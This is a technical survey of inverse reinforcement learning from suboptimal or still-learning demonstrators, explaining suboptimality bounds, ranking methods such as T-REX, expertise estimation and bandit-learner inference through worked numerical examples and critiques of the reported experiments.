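*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the observer sees one optimal demonstrator and some weaker ones, each with a known bound on how much reward they lose compared with the optimal one. Suppose an optimal cyclist always takes street A and a weaker one always takes street B. The streets lead to the same place, so only the rewards for the streets matter, and both are between 0 and 1. Each possible pair of rewards is a point in a square. The optimal cyclist's choice shows that A is worth at least as much as B, which rules out half of the square. If the weaker cyclist loses at most 0.2, then A is worth at most 0.2 more than B, which leaves only a narrow band along the diagonal.

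| Bound on the weaker cyclist's loss | Share of the square that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% |

The remaining rewards fill ½ − (1 − b)²/2 of the square, where b is the upper bound on the weaker cyclist's loss. The optimal cyclist shows which street is better, and the weaker one shows that the difference is small. The method also works with a lower bound on the loss. If the observer knows that the weaker cyclist loses at least 0.2, the remaining rewards fill 32% of the square, and A is better by at least 0.2 in all of them.

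In a larger MDP, the bound limits the penalties ζ(s, a) in the feasible reward set, which measure how much worse than optimal an action is if the optimal demonstrator never takes it. For a weaker demonstrator with policy π, and for every starting state,

Σ N(s) π(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ b

The sum runs over all states and over the actions that the optimal demonstrator never takes, and N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The left side is the total value that the weaker demonstrator loses through its mistakes. The penalties enter only as a weighted sum, so each demonstrator adds a set of linear constraints.

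A weaker demonstrator therefore provides information only about actions that it takes and the optimal demonstrator avoids, and it provides more about those it takes often. With γ = 0.9 and no weaker demonstrators, a penalty can be as large as 10. If a weaker demonstrator with a bound of 0.5 always takes a particular action in a certain state, the penalty for that action is at most 0.5. If it takes the action only one time in ten, the penalty can be as large as 5.

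Poiani and colleagues checked this on a ten-state model of forest management, using the intermediate policies of a planning algorithm as the weaker demonstrators. The largest possible penalty fell well below 10 for many actions. The bounds were exact because they calculated them from the true reward.

### The cost in data

Weaker demonstrators shrink the feasible set, but they don't reduce the number of queries needed to estimate it. The theory assumes a simulator that the observer can query at any state and action. Each query returns a random next state and one action from each demonstrator. The observer wants an estimated set that is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Two sets are within ε of each other if every reward in either set has a reward in the other that differs from it by at most ε in every state and action.

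*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) traces the history of this problem. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues gave the first analysis in 2021, and Metelli and colleagues followed in 2023 with the first lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs, for a single optimal demonstrator and tasks of fixed length. Poiani and colleagues extended that bound to discounted tasks. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants, the number of queries is at least

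S A (S + log(1/δ)) / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples required. This requirement applies even when weaker demonstrators are present, because the observer still has to learn which rewards fit the optimal demonstrator's behavior.

The weaker demonstrators can add a cost of their own, because the observer also has to estimate how often they make each mistake. Let p be the smallest probability with which any of them takes an action that it ever takes, and let b be the largest of their bounds. If b is smaller than p, there are problems that require at least

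b² S log(1/δ) / (ε² p³)

queries, and the total requirement is the larger of the two numbers. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the second number can exceed the first only if some weaker demonstrator takes an action less than about once in 1,000 visits. So the extra cost comes from rare mistakes.

A simple algorithm that samples every state and action equally often meets these lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, as long as b is no larger than p. If b is larger than p, the algorithm's guarantee can be up to 1/(1 − γ)² times worse than the baseline, or 100 times at γ = 0.9, and nobody knows whether a better algorithm could avoid this. The query count also understates how much data the method needs, because one query returns an action from every demonstrator. Poiani and colleagues note that their simulator therefore provides more per query than the usual one. If the observer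 has to sample each demonstrator separately, the number of extra samples grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators.

### Removing the optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator altogether. They describe each demonstrator by its occupancy measure, the share of its discounted time that it spends taking each action in each state:

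d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which it takes a in s

With γ = 0.9, the first step counts for 10% of the total, the second for 9% and the third for 8.1%, and the shares of all the steps add up to 100%. The demonstrator's average discounted reward is the sum of each step's share multiplied by the reward for the state and action at that step. Its loss is how far this average falls below the highest average that any policy could achieve. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions, because otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply every loss by ten.

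Checking a bound seems to require the best policy for every candidate reward. Linear programming avoids this. Take any list of numbers v(s), one per state, that satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. Applying the Bellman equations to such a list can only lower its numbers, and applying them repeatedly leads to the optimal values, so v is nowhere below the optimal values. The optimal values satisfy the inequalities too. Demonstrator k therefore stays within its bound bₖ exactly when some such v also satisfies

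(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ bₖ

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The optimal values depend only on the reward, so one v works for all the demonstrators. The unknowns r and v appear only in weighted sums with known weights, which means that a standard solver can search for both at once.

Imperfect demonstrators can be informative on their own, as the two streets show. Suppose one cyclist always takes B and loses at most 0.2, while another takes A three times in four and loses at most 0.05. If A is better, the second cyclist loses a quarter of the difference, so A is better by at most 0.2. If B is better, the second cyclist loses three quarters of the difference, so B is better by at most 0.067. About 24% of the square remains, and A is better in roughly three quarters of that area. The evidence favors A even though neither cyclist is optimal, but it doesn't prove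 that A is better.

More data of this kind can't settle it either. Under a flat reward, which is the same everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the flat reward satisfies every possible bound on the demonstrators' losses. If all the bounds are above zero, any reward close enough to flat also satisfies them, even one that slightly favours the wrong street. Without a demonstrator whose bound is zero, the observer can limit how wrong the inferred reward is but can't rule out every wrong reward.

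### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set, because it only adds constraints. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than its largest loss under any reward in the existing set.

They also give a condition that is easier to check. If the earlier demonstrators have used n different state-action pairs, and the newcomer spends a share α of its discounted time on other pairs, the set is certain to shrink when the newcomer's bound is below α/n. This is because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward of 1/n for every pair already used and 0 for the rest. The newcomer loses α/n under this reward, so a smaller bound rules it out. The condition is strict, since with 100 pairs already used and a newcomer who spends 30% of its discounted time on others, the bound must be below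 0.003. A demonstrator with a looser bound may still help, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Two further theorems give upper limits on the mismatch, which is the largest loss the truly optimal policy would have under any reward in the feasible set. Both assume that every bound is correct and that the observer knows the occupancy measures exactly.

One theorem depends on closeness to optimal behaviour. The observer may blend the demonstrators by taking a weighted average of their occupancy measures and of their bounds. The mismatch is then at most

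(total difference between the blend and optimal behaviour) + (the blend's bound)

This follows because, under any feasible reward, the blend loses no more than its own bound. Since no reward exceeds 1, replacing the blend with optimal behaviour changes the average reward by at most the total difference between them. If a blend spends 10% of its time on the wrong actions, the total difference is 0.2, because the 10% counts both as time added to the wrong actions and as time missing from the right ones. If the blend's bound is 0.05, the mismatch is at most 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

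The other theorem relies on coverage and can apply even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. For every wrong reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy would lose more than some amount δ, the theorem requires a demonstrator that meets two conditions. Under some correct reward, the demonstrator's loss must be within δ of its bound. The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator must also be larger under the wrong reward than under that correct one. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds its bound, which rules that reward out. If every wrong reward has such a demonstrator, the mismatch is at most δ, and a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

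This condition requires more than coverage in the ordinary sense of visiting many states. The bounds must be nearly exact, because a demonstrator with a loose bound can't rule out any rewards. The policy that is optimal under the true reward must also earn more than at least one demonstrator under every wrong reward. In the two-street example, always taking A is optimal, but it earns less than both cyclists under rewards that make B better, so the theorem can't exclude those rewards.

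### Choosing one reward from the set

A machine that has to act needs a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, group existing approaches by whether they pick any feasible reward, guard against the worst one, or average over all of them. They favour averaging, but show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They correct this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average reward.

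Kim and colleagues instead choose the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a baseline policy by the most. They say the baseline should be much worse than the demonstrators, and suggest a random policy if no natural baseline exists. This rules out the flat reward, under which all policies do equally well, but the chosen reward can favour the wrong option. The two cyclists take A only 37.5% of the time on average, while a random policy takes it half the time, so the method selects a reward that favours B. If A is really better, the average cyclist is worse than random and the baseline isn't valid, but we couldn't tell this from the behaviour alone.

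They also describe two optional constraints. One makes actions that no demonstrator took worse by a fixed margin. The other uses comparisons between demonstrators, such as knowing that one outperforms another by at least 0.1. A flat reward can't satisfy a comparison like this.

### Shortcuts in a grid and tools for a language model

For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each carrying an agent from one square to another. Each demonstrator ignored the portals it didn't know. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single portal, so none was close to optimal. The observer saw 100 journeys of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table gives the loss of the optimal policy under the inferred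 reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Suboptimality bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Suboptimality bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

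The result is more impressive in the series where each demonstrator knew one portal. The method based on bounds combined what each of them knew. Maximum entropy hardly improved with 20 times as many demonstrators, because it fits the reward to their average behavior, which misses nearly every portal.

But the measure somewhat favours that method. A flat reward would score a perfect 0, and the bounds push the inferred reward towards flatness by limiting how much anyone can lose under it. Maximum entropy had no such limit and used a fixed β of 1 for every demonstrator. The numbers therefore don't measure how much better a machine would act with one reward than with the other.

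The second experiment used a different measure, partly because losses are sensitive to the scale of the reward. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and exponentiation. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues tested whether the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the bounds, it did so 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. The average was 70.2% with the bounds and 32.3% with maximum entropy, which did worse than guessing.

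This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds either. The method based on bounds also received, as its baseline, a bad answer to every question, with "unknown" in place of every tool. Maximum entropy received only the demonstrators' answers, most of which contained the same placeholder. Some of the improvement may have come from the bad answers, which showed what to avoid.

### Where the bounds come from

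A bound that is too loose does no harm, but it may be useless. Poiani and colleagues point out that even a crude overestimate is valid. They also derive some bounds from other knowledge about the demonstrator, without knowing the reward. If a demonstrator is optimal except that it uses a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, its loss is at most

2 |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

For a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90, this gives a bound of 2.2, where the largest possible loss is 10. For 0.95 the bound is 20, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss. A similar formula covers demonstrators with false beliefs about transition probabilities. At γ = 0.9, it becomes useless once the demonstrator misjudges the probability of a single outcome by about three percentage points. These formulas can therefore give useful bounds when the demonstrator's faults are small and well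 understood, but larger faults require judging directly how good the demonstrator is.

A bound that is too tight is more dangerous than one that is too loose. Suppose street A is worth 0.5 more than street B, but the bound on the loss of the cyclist who always takes B is set at 0.2. The true reward is then excluded from the feasible set, and every remaining reward understates A's advantage over B. The observer gets no warning, because the linear program still has a solution, as a flat reward satisfies even bounds of zero. Only extra constraints that exclude flat rewards, such as known differences between demonstrators, could make the program infeasible and so expose the error.

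When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and gradually tightening them while watching performance on validation data and the penalties for violated constraints. In the version for large problems, a neural network trades off violations against the demonstrators' lead over the baseline, so rising penalties may indicate that the bounds are too tight. But the penalties are a weak signal because the network can also reduce them by making the reward flatter.

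Validation performance is a better signal only if someone can measure it. Scoring the observer on how well it predicts more of the same demonstrators' behaviour would reward it for reproducing their mistakes. Judging whether a policy is good requires either the true reward, which the observer lacks and is using demonstrations to replace, or a person who can recognise good results. If such a person is available, the heuristic is reasonable, but the outcome then depends heavily on that person's judgement.

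The experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Kim and colleagues gave every demonstrator a bound of 0.1, including the one who knew all 20 portals. This suggests that a rough common value can be enough, but it doesn't show whether accurate individual bounds would help or whether the tuning procedure would find them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies, because a bound is a claim about how well someone pursues their goals, and behaviour alone can't establish such a claim.

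### Ranking demonstrations instead

People may find it easier to judge which of two attempts was better than to say how much either one lost. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns from such judgements. A neural network assigns a reward to each state. Training makes the given rankings probable under the logistic formula used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with β = 1 and each demonstration's total reward in place of a response's reward. A separate reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward. T-REX aims to find what improves as demonstrations get better and to continue in that direction. On Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration, and T-REX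 also tolerated some errors in the rankings. The rankings for the robots came from the true reward, so a person would have had to rank the demonstrations equally well.

Any strict ranking excludes the flat reward, which suboptimality bounds can't do. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, show that if comparisons cut through the space of possible rewards at random, each one halves the ambiguity, so seven would remove 99% of it. Real comparisons overlap and remove less. They also prove that a machine is certain to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator's loss exceeds

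(difference between the machine's behaviour and optimal behaviour) + 2 × (largest error in the reward) / (1 − γ)

where the first term compares how much of each feature the two accumulate. With γ = 0.9 and a reward that is wrong by at most 0.01 in any state, the second term is 0.2. A bad demonstrator is thus easier to beat than a good one, provided that the observer can still learn an accurate reward.

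D-REX needs no human rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, and assumes that more noise means worse performance. Features that become more common with noise then receive lower rewards. The assumption fails if the demonstrator is worse than random. If a cyclist always takes route B when route A is better, noise makes the imitation take A more often, so D-REX gives A the lower reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks, and proposes inferring the demonstrators' different skill levels from the mixed data.

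Kim and colleagues prove that ranking can fail even when every comparison is correct. In their example, action A is worth 1, while B and C are worth 0. One demonstrator always takes A, two nearly always take B but occasionally take A, and one always takes C. The observer learns that the first three are each better than the last. The two who favour B outnumber the one who always takes A, so the reward that best explains the comparisons assigns all the value to B and none to A. The method based on bounds avoids this mistake when the demonstrator who always takes A has a bound of zero.

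The contrast is less damaging to ranking than it looks, because the bound of zero identifies the optimal demonstrator, while the rankings in the example leave out any comparison between that demonstrator and the two who prefer B. Adding those two comparisons makes the same ranking formula select A, as long as the pair take A rarely enough. More comparisons won't help when demonstrators with different specialities are equally good overall, as in the series where each knew one portal, because there is then no strict order to learn from.

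### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduces IRLEED, a method that requires only a record of which demonstrator produced which data, without bounds or rankings. It assumes that demonstrator i pursues a shared true reward plus a personal deviation, and chooses actions by the maximum-entropy formula with its own precision βᵢ. The observer fits the shared reward, the deviations and the precisions together, so demonstrators with higher precision have more influence on the fit.

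Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the standard method, applied to pooled data, produces a policy that is only as good as the average demonstrator, whereas IRLEED can do better. Across 121 simulated gridworld settings, each with five demonstrators, IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than maximum entropy. The simulated demonstrators followed the model that IRLEED assumes, with deviations that averaged zero. For the Atari game Space Invaders, they combined data from a trained expert policy with recordings of human players. IRLEED scored 910, against 755 for a version of the method that ignored who had produced the data. Outside the gridworld, they measured only how well the resulting policy performed, not whether the learned reward was right.

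The data don't determine how to divide a distorted reward into its shared and personal parts. If one cyclist values street A over B by 1 and another by 3, the shared preference could be 2, with deviations of −1 and +1, or −5, with deviations of +6 and +8. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore can't guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward. In practice they add a penalty on large deviations, which here would favour a shared preference of 2. This amounts to assuming that people's biases roughly cancel out. If every demonstrator gives in to the same temptation, IRLEED will treat the temptation as part of what they all want.

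Kim and colleagues prove that a simpler version of IRLEED, in which the observer sets each β in advance from the declared bound, can rank options wrongly. Suppose A is better than B, one good demonstrator takes A 99% of the time, and 27 bad demonstrators always take B. The good demonstrator has a bound of 0.01 and a β of 10, and the bad ones each have a bound of 1 and a β of 1. Using maximum entropy, the observer infers that B is better by at least 0.5, because the weak evidence from the 27 bad demonstrators adds up to more than the strong evidence from the good one. Under suboptimality bounds, the good demonstrator alone keeps the mismatch to 0.03 or less, and adding bad demonstrators changes nothing because a bound of 1 excludes no rewards. The proof doesn't cover IRLEED itself, which estimates β and could explain the bad demonstrators' choices by personal deviations.

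## Inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning

A weak demonstrator may be a beginner. Unlike permanent biases, a beginner's mistakes fade with experience, and the way they fade is evidence about the reward. Suppose a cyclist new to a city tries the hill road, then the flat road, and never takes the hill again. The order of her trips shows that she settled on the flat road once she could compare the two, so she found it better. The time a learner takes to drop an option is also evidence, because people usually abandon a terrible option sooner than a slightly worse one.

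According to *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), when Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

### What a change in behaviour reveals

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found that a learner can reveal more about her preferences than someone who already knows the task. In their simplest example, a person chooses twice between actions A and B. A yields an apple with probability 1 − ε and otherwise a banana, and B does the reverse. The observer sees the fruit but doesn't know which the person prefers. When ε = 0.5, the actions are equivalent, so a person who knows the odds has no reason to prefer either, and her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes.

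A person's choices can reveal which fruit she likes even while she is learning how likely each action is to produce it. Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other −1, her estimates for both actions start at 0, and she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. She tries A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she now values A 1 higher than B and repeats it 73% of the time. If she likes bananas, she repeats it only 27% of the time. Seeing her repeat A therefore multiplies the odds that she likes apples by 2.7, whatever ε is. When the outcomes are reliable (ε = 0), a person who already knows the probabilities reveals more, since each choice of A multiplies those odds by 7.4.

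Giles and Chan found the same pattern on a slippery 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards. With β = 2, a simulated learner could provide more information than a demonstrator with a fixed policy, but with β = 10 the fixed-policy demonstrator provided more. In small random MDPs, the learner's trajectories together revealed more than the demonstrator's, even though each one revealed less, because a demonstrator with a fixed policy keeps repeating much the same trajectory.

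Another test used four rewards that differed only by shaping, so a demonstrator that had finished learning would behave identically under all four. Yet with β = 5 the observer became certain of the learner's true reward. Shaping doesn't cancel out while the agent is learning, because its estimates for actions it has tried include the added amount, while its estimates for untried actions are still 0. The observer can use this difference only because it knows the learner's initial estimates, which nobody would know for a real person.

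Wrongly assuming that a learner's policy was fixed made the inferred reward much less accurate. After 181 journeys on the grid, an observer who assumed this gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was learning, but had one setting of the learning rule wrong, usually did much better. Giles and Chan note that this supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them, though they didn't test any of this on people.

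### From policy improvements to gradient steps

Jacq and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this problem in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). They assumed that the learner improves its policy by working out how good each action in each state would be if it kept its present policy afterwards, and then choosing actions by the exponential formula. The logarithm of the new policy then gives the action values under the old one, up to a constant in each state, and the observer can use these to infer a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli object that people and many algorithms sometimes get worse before they get better.

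They assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. The policy has adjustable settings θ, and the reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w. The observer has records from several stages of learning and looks for the weights, initial settings and step sizes η that maximise the log-likelihood

Σₜ Σ log π(a | s; θₜ), where θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ ∇J(θₜ; w)

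The outer sum runs over the stages and the inner sum over the actions recorded at each stage. J is the expected discounted reward, and ∇J is its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase.

A learner chooses between streets A and B, taking A with probability p = logistic(θ). The gradient of its expected reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between A and B. At θ = 0, p is one half, so the gradient is a quarter of the difference. If the step size is 1 and one step raises θ from 0 to 0.5, so that the learner takes A 62% of the time, A's reward must be 2 higher than B's. If the step size is unknown, a difference of 1 with a step size of 2 explains the change equally well.

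Maximising this likelihood directly is impractical, because every stage depends on all the earlier ones through repeated gradients. Ramponi and colleagues therefore fit a separate policy to each stage, then use least squares to find the weights and step sizes that best explain the changes between these policies. In a gridworld, their method recovered the reward from four kinds of learner, including some that didn't follow the gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on a policy-gradient learner and needed more stages for two of the others. The new method also did better on simulated robots, but there it had reward features designed for each robot, while the older method had to fit a neural network.

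Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, used a neural network to represent the reward, which removed the need for hand-made features. They fitted one policy to each group of 15 consecutive journeys. A larger group provides more data but mixes policies from different stages of learning. In a 7-by-7 grid, the rough shape of the reward began to appear from the first 750 of the learner's 5,000 journeys. The observer knew the learner's update rule and step size.

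Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a related problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. In their version, a robot assists a person who is still learning which option is best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues point out that the 2019 results concern how well the robot assists the person, not how well it infers the reward. They also consider the 2019 models, which treat the person as noisily optimal or greedy, more restrictive than their own.

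### What an observer can infer without the learning rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer if it knows only how fast the learner improves. One of their examples is a system that recommends films to someone who is still learning which genres they enjoy. The learner sees a reward after every action, while the observer sees only the actions and the states. The observer updates its prediction of the reward at every step.

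The analysis covers two models of the learner. A no-regret learner loses at most f(T) in total over T steps, compared with always taking the best option, where f grows more slowly than T. Its average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. A learner that converges to Boltzmann rationality applies the Boltzmann formula to its current reward estimates at each step. The largest error in its estimates at each step, summed over all steps, also grows more slowly than T. This learner's estimates improve, but its choices stay noisy. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, it will still pick the worse one 27% of the time after a million steps, so it isn't a no-regret learner.

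They measure the observer's error in three ways, each added up over all the steps:

- The best-response distance is the true reward that a machine would lose by always taking the best action under the predicted reward.
- The policy divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policies that the predicted and true rewards imply.
- The largest reward error is the biggest difference between the predicted and true reward of any option.

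A prediction method succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than T. The table shows the results for a single repeated choice, and those for MDPs follow the same pattern.

| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Learner converging to Boltzmann rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Guaranteed: at most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured |
| Policy divergence | Impossible | Conjectured: of order β√(AT) with A options |
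| Largest reward error | Impossible | Guaranteed, counting from when the learner has tried every option |

The guarantee for no-regret learners comes from a simple strategy. At each step, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for the option the learner took last and 0 for every other option. A machine that maximises this prediction copies the learner one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its first action, a guess, loses at most 1. After that, it loses what the learner lost one step earlier, so if the learner's regret over T steps is at most f(T), the machine's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). With T = 10,000 and f(T) = 200, the total is at most 201, or about 0.02 per step.

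This is imitation expressed as a reward. The prediction contains no information about options other than the one the learner just took, so it is no use if the best option becomes unavailable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that identifying only the best action may not be very useful in practice.

For MDPs, they state the same guarantee with the number of states in place of the 1, if the observer predicts the last action taken in each state. This seems to also require that mistakes can be undone. Suppose the first action leads into one of two rooms with no way out, and one room gives a reward of 1 per step while the other gives nothing. A learner that enters the rewarding room has no regret. But the observer has to make its first prediction before it has seen anything, and the measure follows the predicted policy from the start, so a wrong guess loses almost T in reward.

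### Why the second-best option stays hidden

An example with two options shows why the other measures fail for a no-regret learner. Suppose the options are worth either (1, 0) or (1, 0.5), and the learner always takes the first. It has no regret and behaves identically in both cases, so the observer can't tell whether the second option is worth 0 or 0.5. The safest prediction is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 at every step, for a total error of 2,500 after 10,000 steps. The policy divergence can't vanish either, because with β = 1 the first pair of values implies choosing the first option 73% of the time and the second pair 62%.

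A learner that has to do well on every problem must explore, because it can't identify the best option without trying the others. But exploration helps an observer infer the missing value only if the learner explores differently when the rewards are different. Guo and colleagues give an example of a learner that explores and still reveals almost nothing. It chooses at random for a number of steps proportional to T^(2/3), which is about 460 when T = 10,000, and then commits to the option with the best average. Its regret grows more slowly than T on every problem, yet its random choices don't depend on the rewards, and its final choice shows only which option had the best average.

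A Boltzmann learner does reveal the second value, because it keeps taking worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer calculates how often the learner has taken each option so far and predicts the reward whose Boltzmann policy matches those frequencies. The rewards must add up to a known total, since adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. With high probability, the largest reward error at step t is at most

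(2/(βκ)) √(2 ln(2AT/δ)/t) + f(t)/(κt)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and κ is the smallest probability of any option, in the record so far or under the true reward. (This formula ignores the difference between t and t − 1.) The left-hand term is the error from having a limited number of choices to count. The other term reflects the learner's own early errors, which the average includes but gradually dilutes. If f(t) = √t, the total error grows roughly like √T, so the average error goes to zero.

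The guarantee depends heavily on κ. For two options worth 1 and 0.5, with T = 10,000, f(t) = √t and a 5% chance of failure, the final bound is about 0.30 when β = 1. This is too loose to guarantee that the options are ranked correctly, although the actual error would probably be a few hundredths at most. When β = 20, the learner takes the worse option about once in 22,000 steps, and the bound is above 300. As the learner chooses better, the observer can therefore guarantee less about the value of the option it rejects.

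At least for a single repeated choice, the guarantee on reward errors implies weaker versions of both entries marked as conjectures. If every predicted reward is within e of the true one, a machine acting on the prediction loses at most 2e, and the policy divergence is at most 2βe. A bound that holds from the first step and doesn't get worse when some options are rare is still unproved.

Copying the learner's last action ignores the history, and averaging over its behaviour treats early actions as errors for later ones to outweigh. Neither strategy uses the direction in which the behaviour changes. To learn from the changes, the observer has to know more about how the learner learns.

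### Using a known learning rule

Guo and colleagues show how much more an observer can infer about rewards by knowing the learner's learning rule. In one rule they study, the learner always takes the option with the highest score, which is the option's average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of choices and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. When the learner switches between two options, their scores must be nearly equal, so the difference in their averages must roughly match the difference in their bonuses, which the observer can calculate from the counts. If T = 10,000 and the learner has tried one option 9,900 times and another 100 times, the bonuses are 0.04 and 0.43, so the first option's average is about 0.39 higher.

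Every such method also has a proven limit on its accuracy. For any learning rule, there are problems in which the observer's expected error about an option is at least 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times the learner tries it. A good learner soon mostly stops trying bad options. Under the standard rules, n for these options grows only in proportion to ln T, where T is the number of steps in the record. Squaring the length of the record, from 10,000 steps to 100 million, therefore cuts this minimum error by only about 30%.

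Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the options instead of what they are really worth. They study learners similar to Thompson sampling, which choose an option more often the more likely it seems to be the best. In one version with two options, the believed difference is

σ_A Φ⁻¹(q_A) − σ_B Φ⁻¹(q_B)

where q is the probability of choosing each option, σ is the learner's uncertainty about it, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The observer can calculate σ from the number of times the learner has tried each option, if it knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are. If the learner picks A 84% of the time and both uncertainties are 0.2, it believes A is better by 0.4. With uncertainties of 0.05, the same 84% would imply a difference of only 0.1.

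The calculation becomes unreliable once the learner settles on one option. With uncertainties of 0.2, the believed difference is 1.24 if the learner picks A 99.9% of the time and 1.49 if it picks A 99.99% of the time, and an observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these rates apart. Near an even split, an equally small change in the rate would alter the difference by less than 0.001. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the steps where the learner is still exploring. The observer also has to estimate the learner's choice probabilities, which takes many choices. In one experiment they solved this by having the learner update its beliefs only once every 500 to 2,000 choices, but few people would update so rarely.

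### Revealed preferences and gradient learners

All these methods assume that some reward drives the behaviour. Economists have a way to test this, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to machines such as radars that adapt to what they detect. Suppose apples cost 1 and bananas 2, and a shopper spends 5 on one apple and two bananas. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends 5 on two apples and one banana. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for 4. Her two choices therefore imply opposite preferences between the baskets, so no fixed preference in which more fruit is always better can explain both.

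Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that some utility function (the economist's term for a reward) explains all the purchases if and only if they contain no such contradictions, including longer cycles of them. Linear programming can then find a family of these functions. Purchases can fail this test because it requires more of any good to be better, whereas a reward of zero always satisfies Ng and Russell's constraints. But failing the test doesn't prove that someone has no stable goal, since the shopper may have been trying both fruits to find out which she liked.

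For learners, Krishnamurthy analyses an observer who watches a series of agents, each adjusting its settings by noisy gradient steps. The observer sees the settings themselves and calculates each gradient from the change between one step and the next. It then moves a point of its own through the space of possible settings. At each step, the point moves in the direction of the learner's gradient, by a large amount if the learner's settings are close to it and hardly at all if they are far away. The observer also adds random noise and a correction for where the learners tend to start. In the long run, the point visits settings x with a frequency proportional to

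exp(β R(x))

where R(x) is the expected reward from using those settings and β is the ratio of the learner's step size to the observer's. If the point spends three times as long near one group of settings as near another, the first is better by ln 3 / β. The logarithm of the visiting frequencies therefore gives a map of R, up to an added constant and an unknown scale.

The method estimates how well each policy performs in one environment, not the reward for each state and action, so a machine couldn't use the estimate to plan in a new environment. It needs many learners, or one that restarts many times, because a single learner converges to one local maximum and provides no information about policies away from its path. In the basic version, the observer must also know the distribution of starting points, and each run must have a limited length. The convergence result holds in the limit of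 very small steps, and Krishnamurthy plans to add an analysis of how accurate the estimate is after a finite number of steps.

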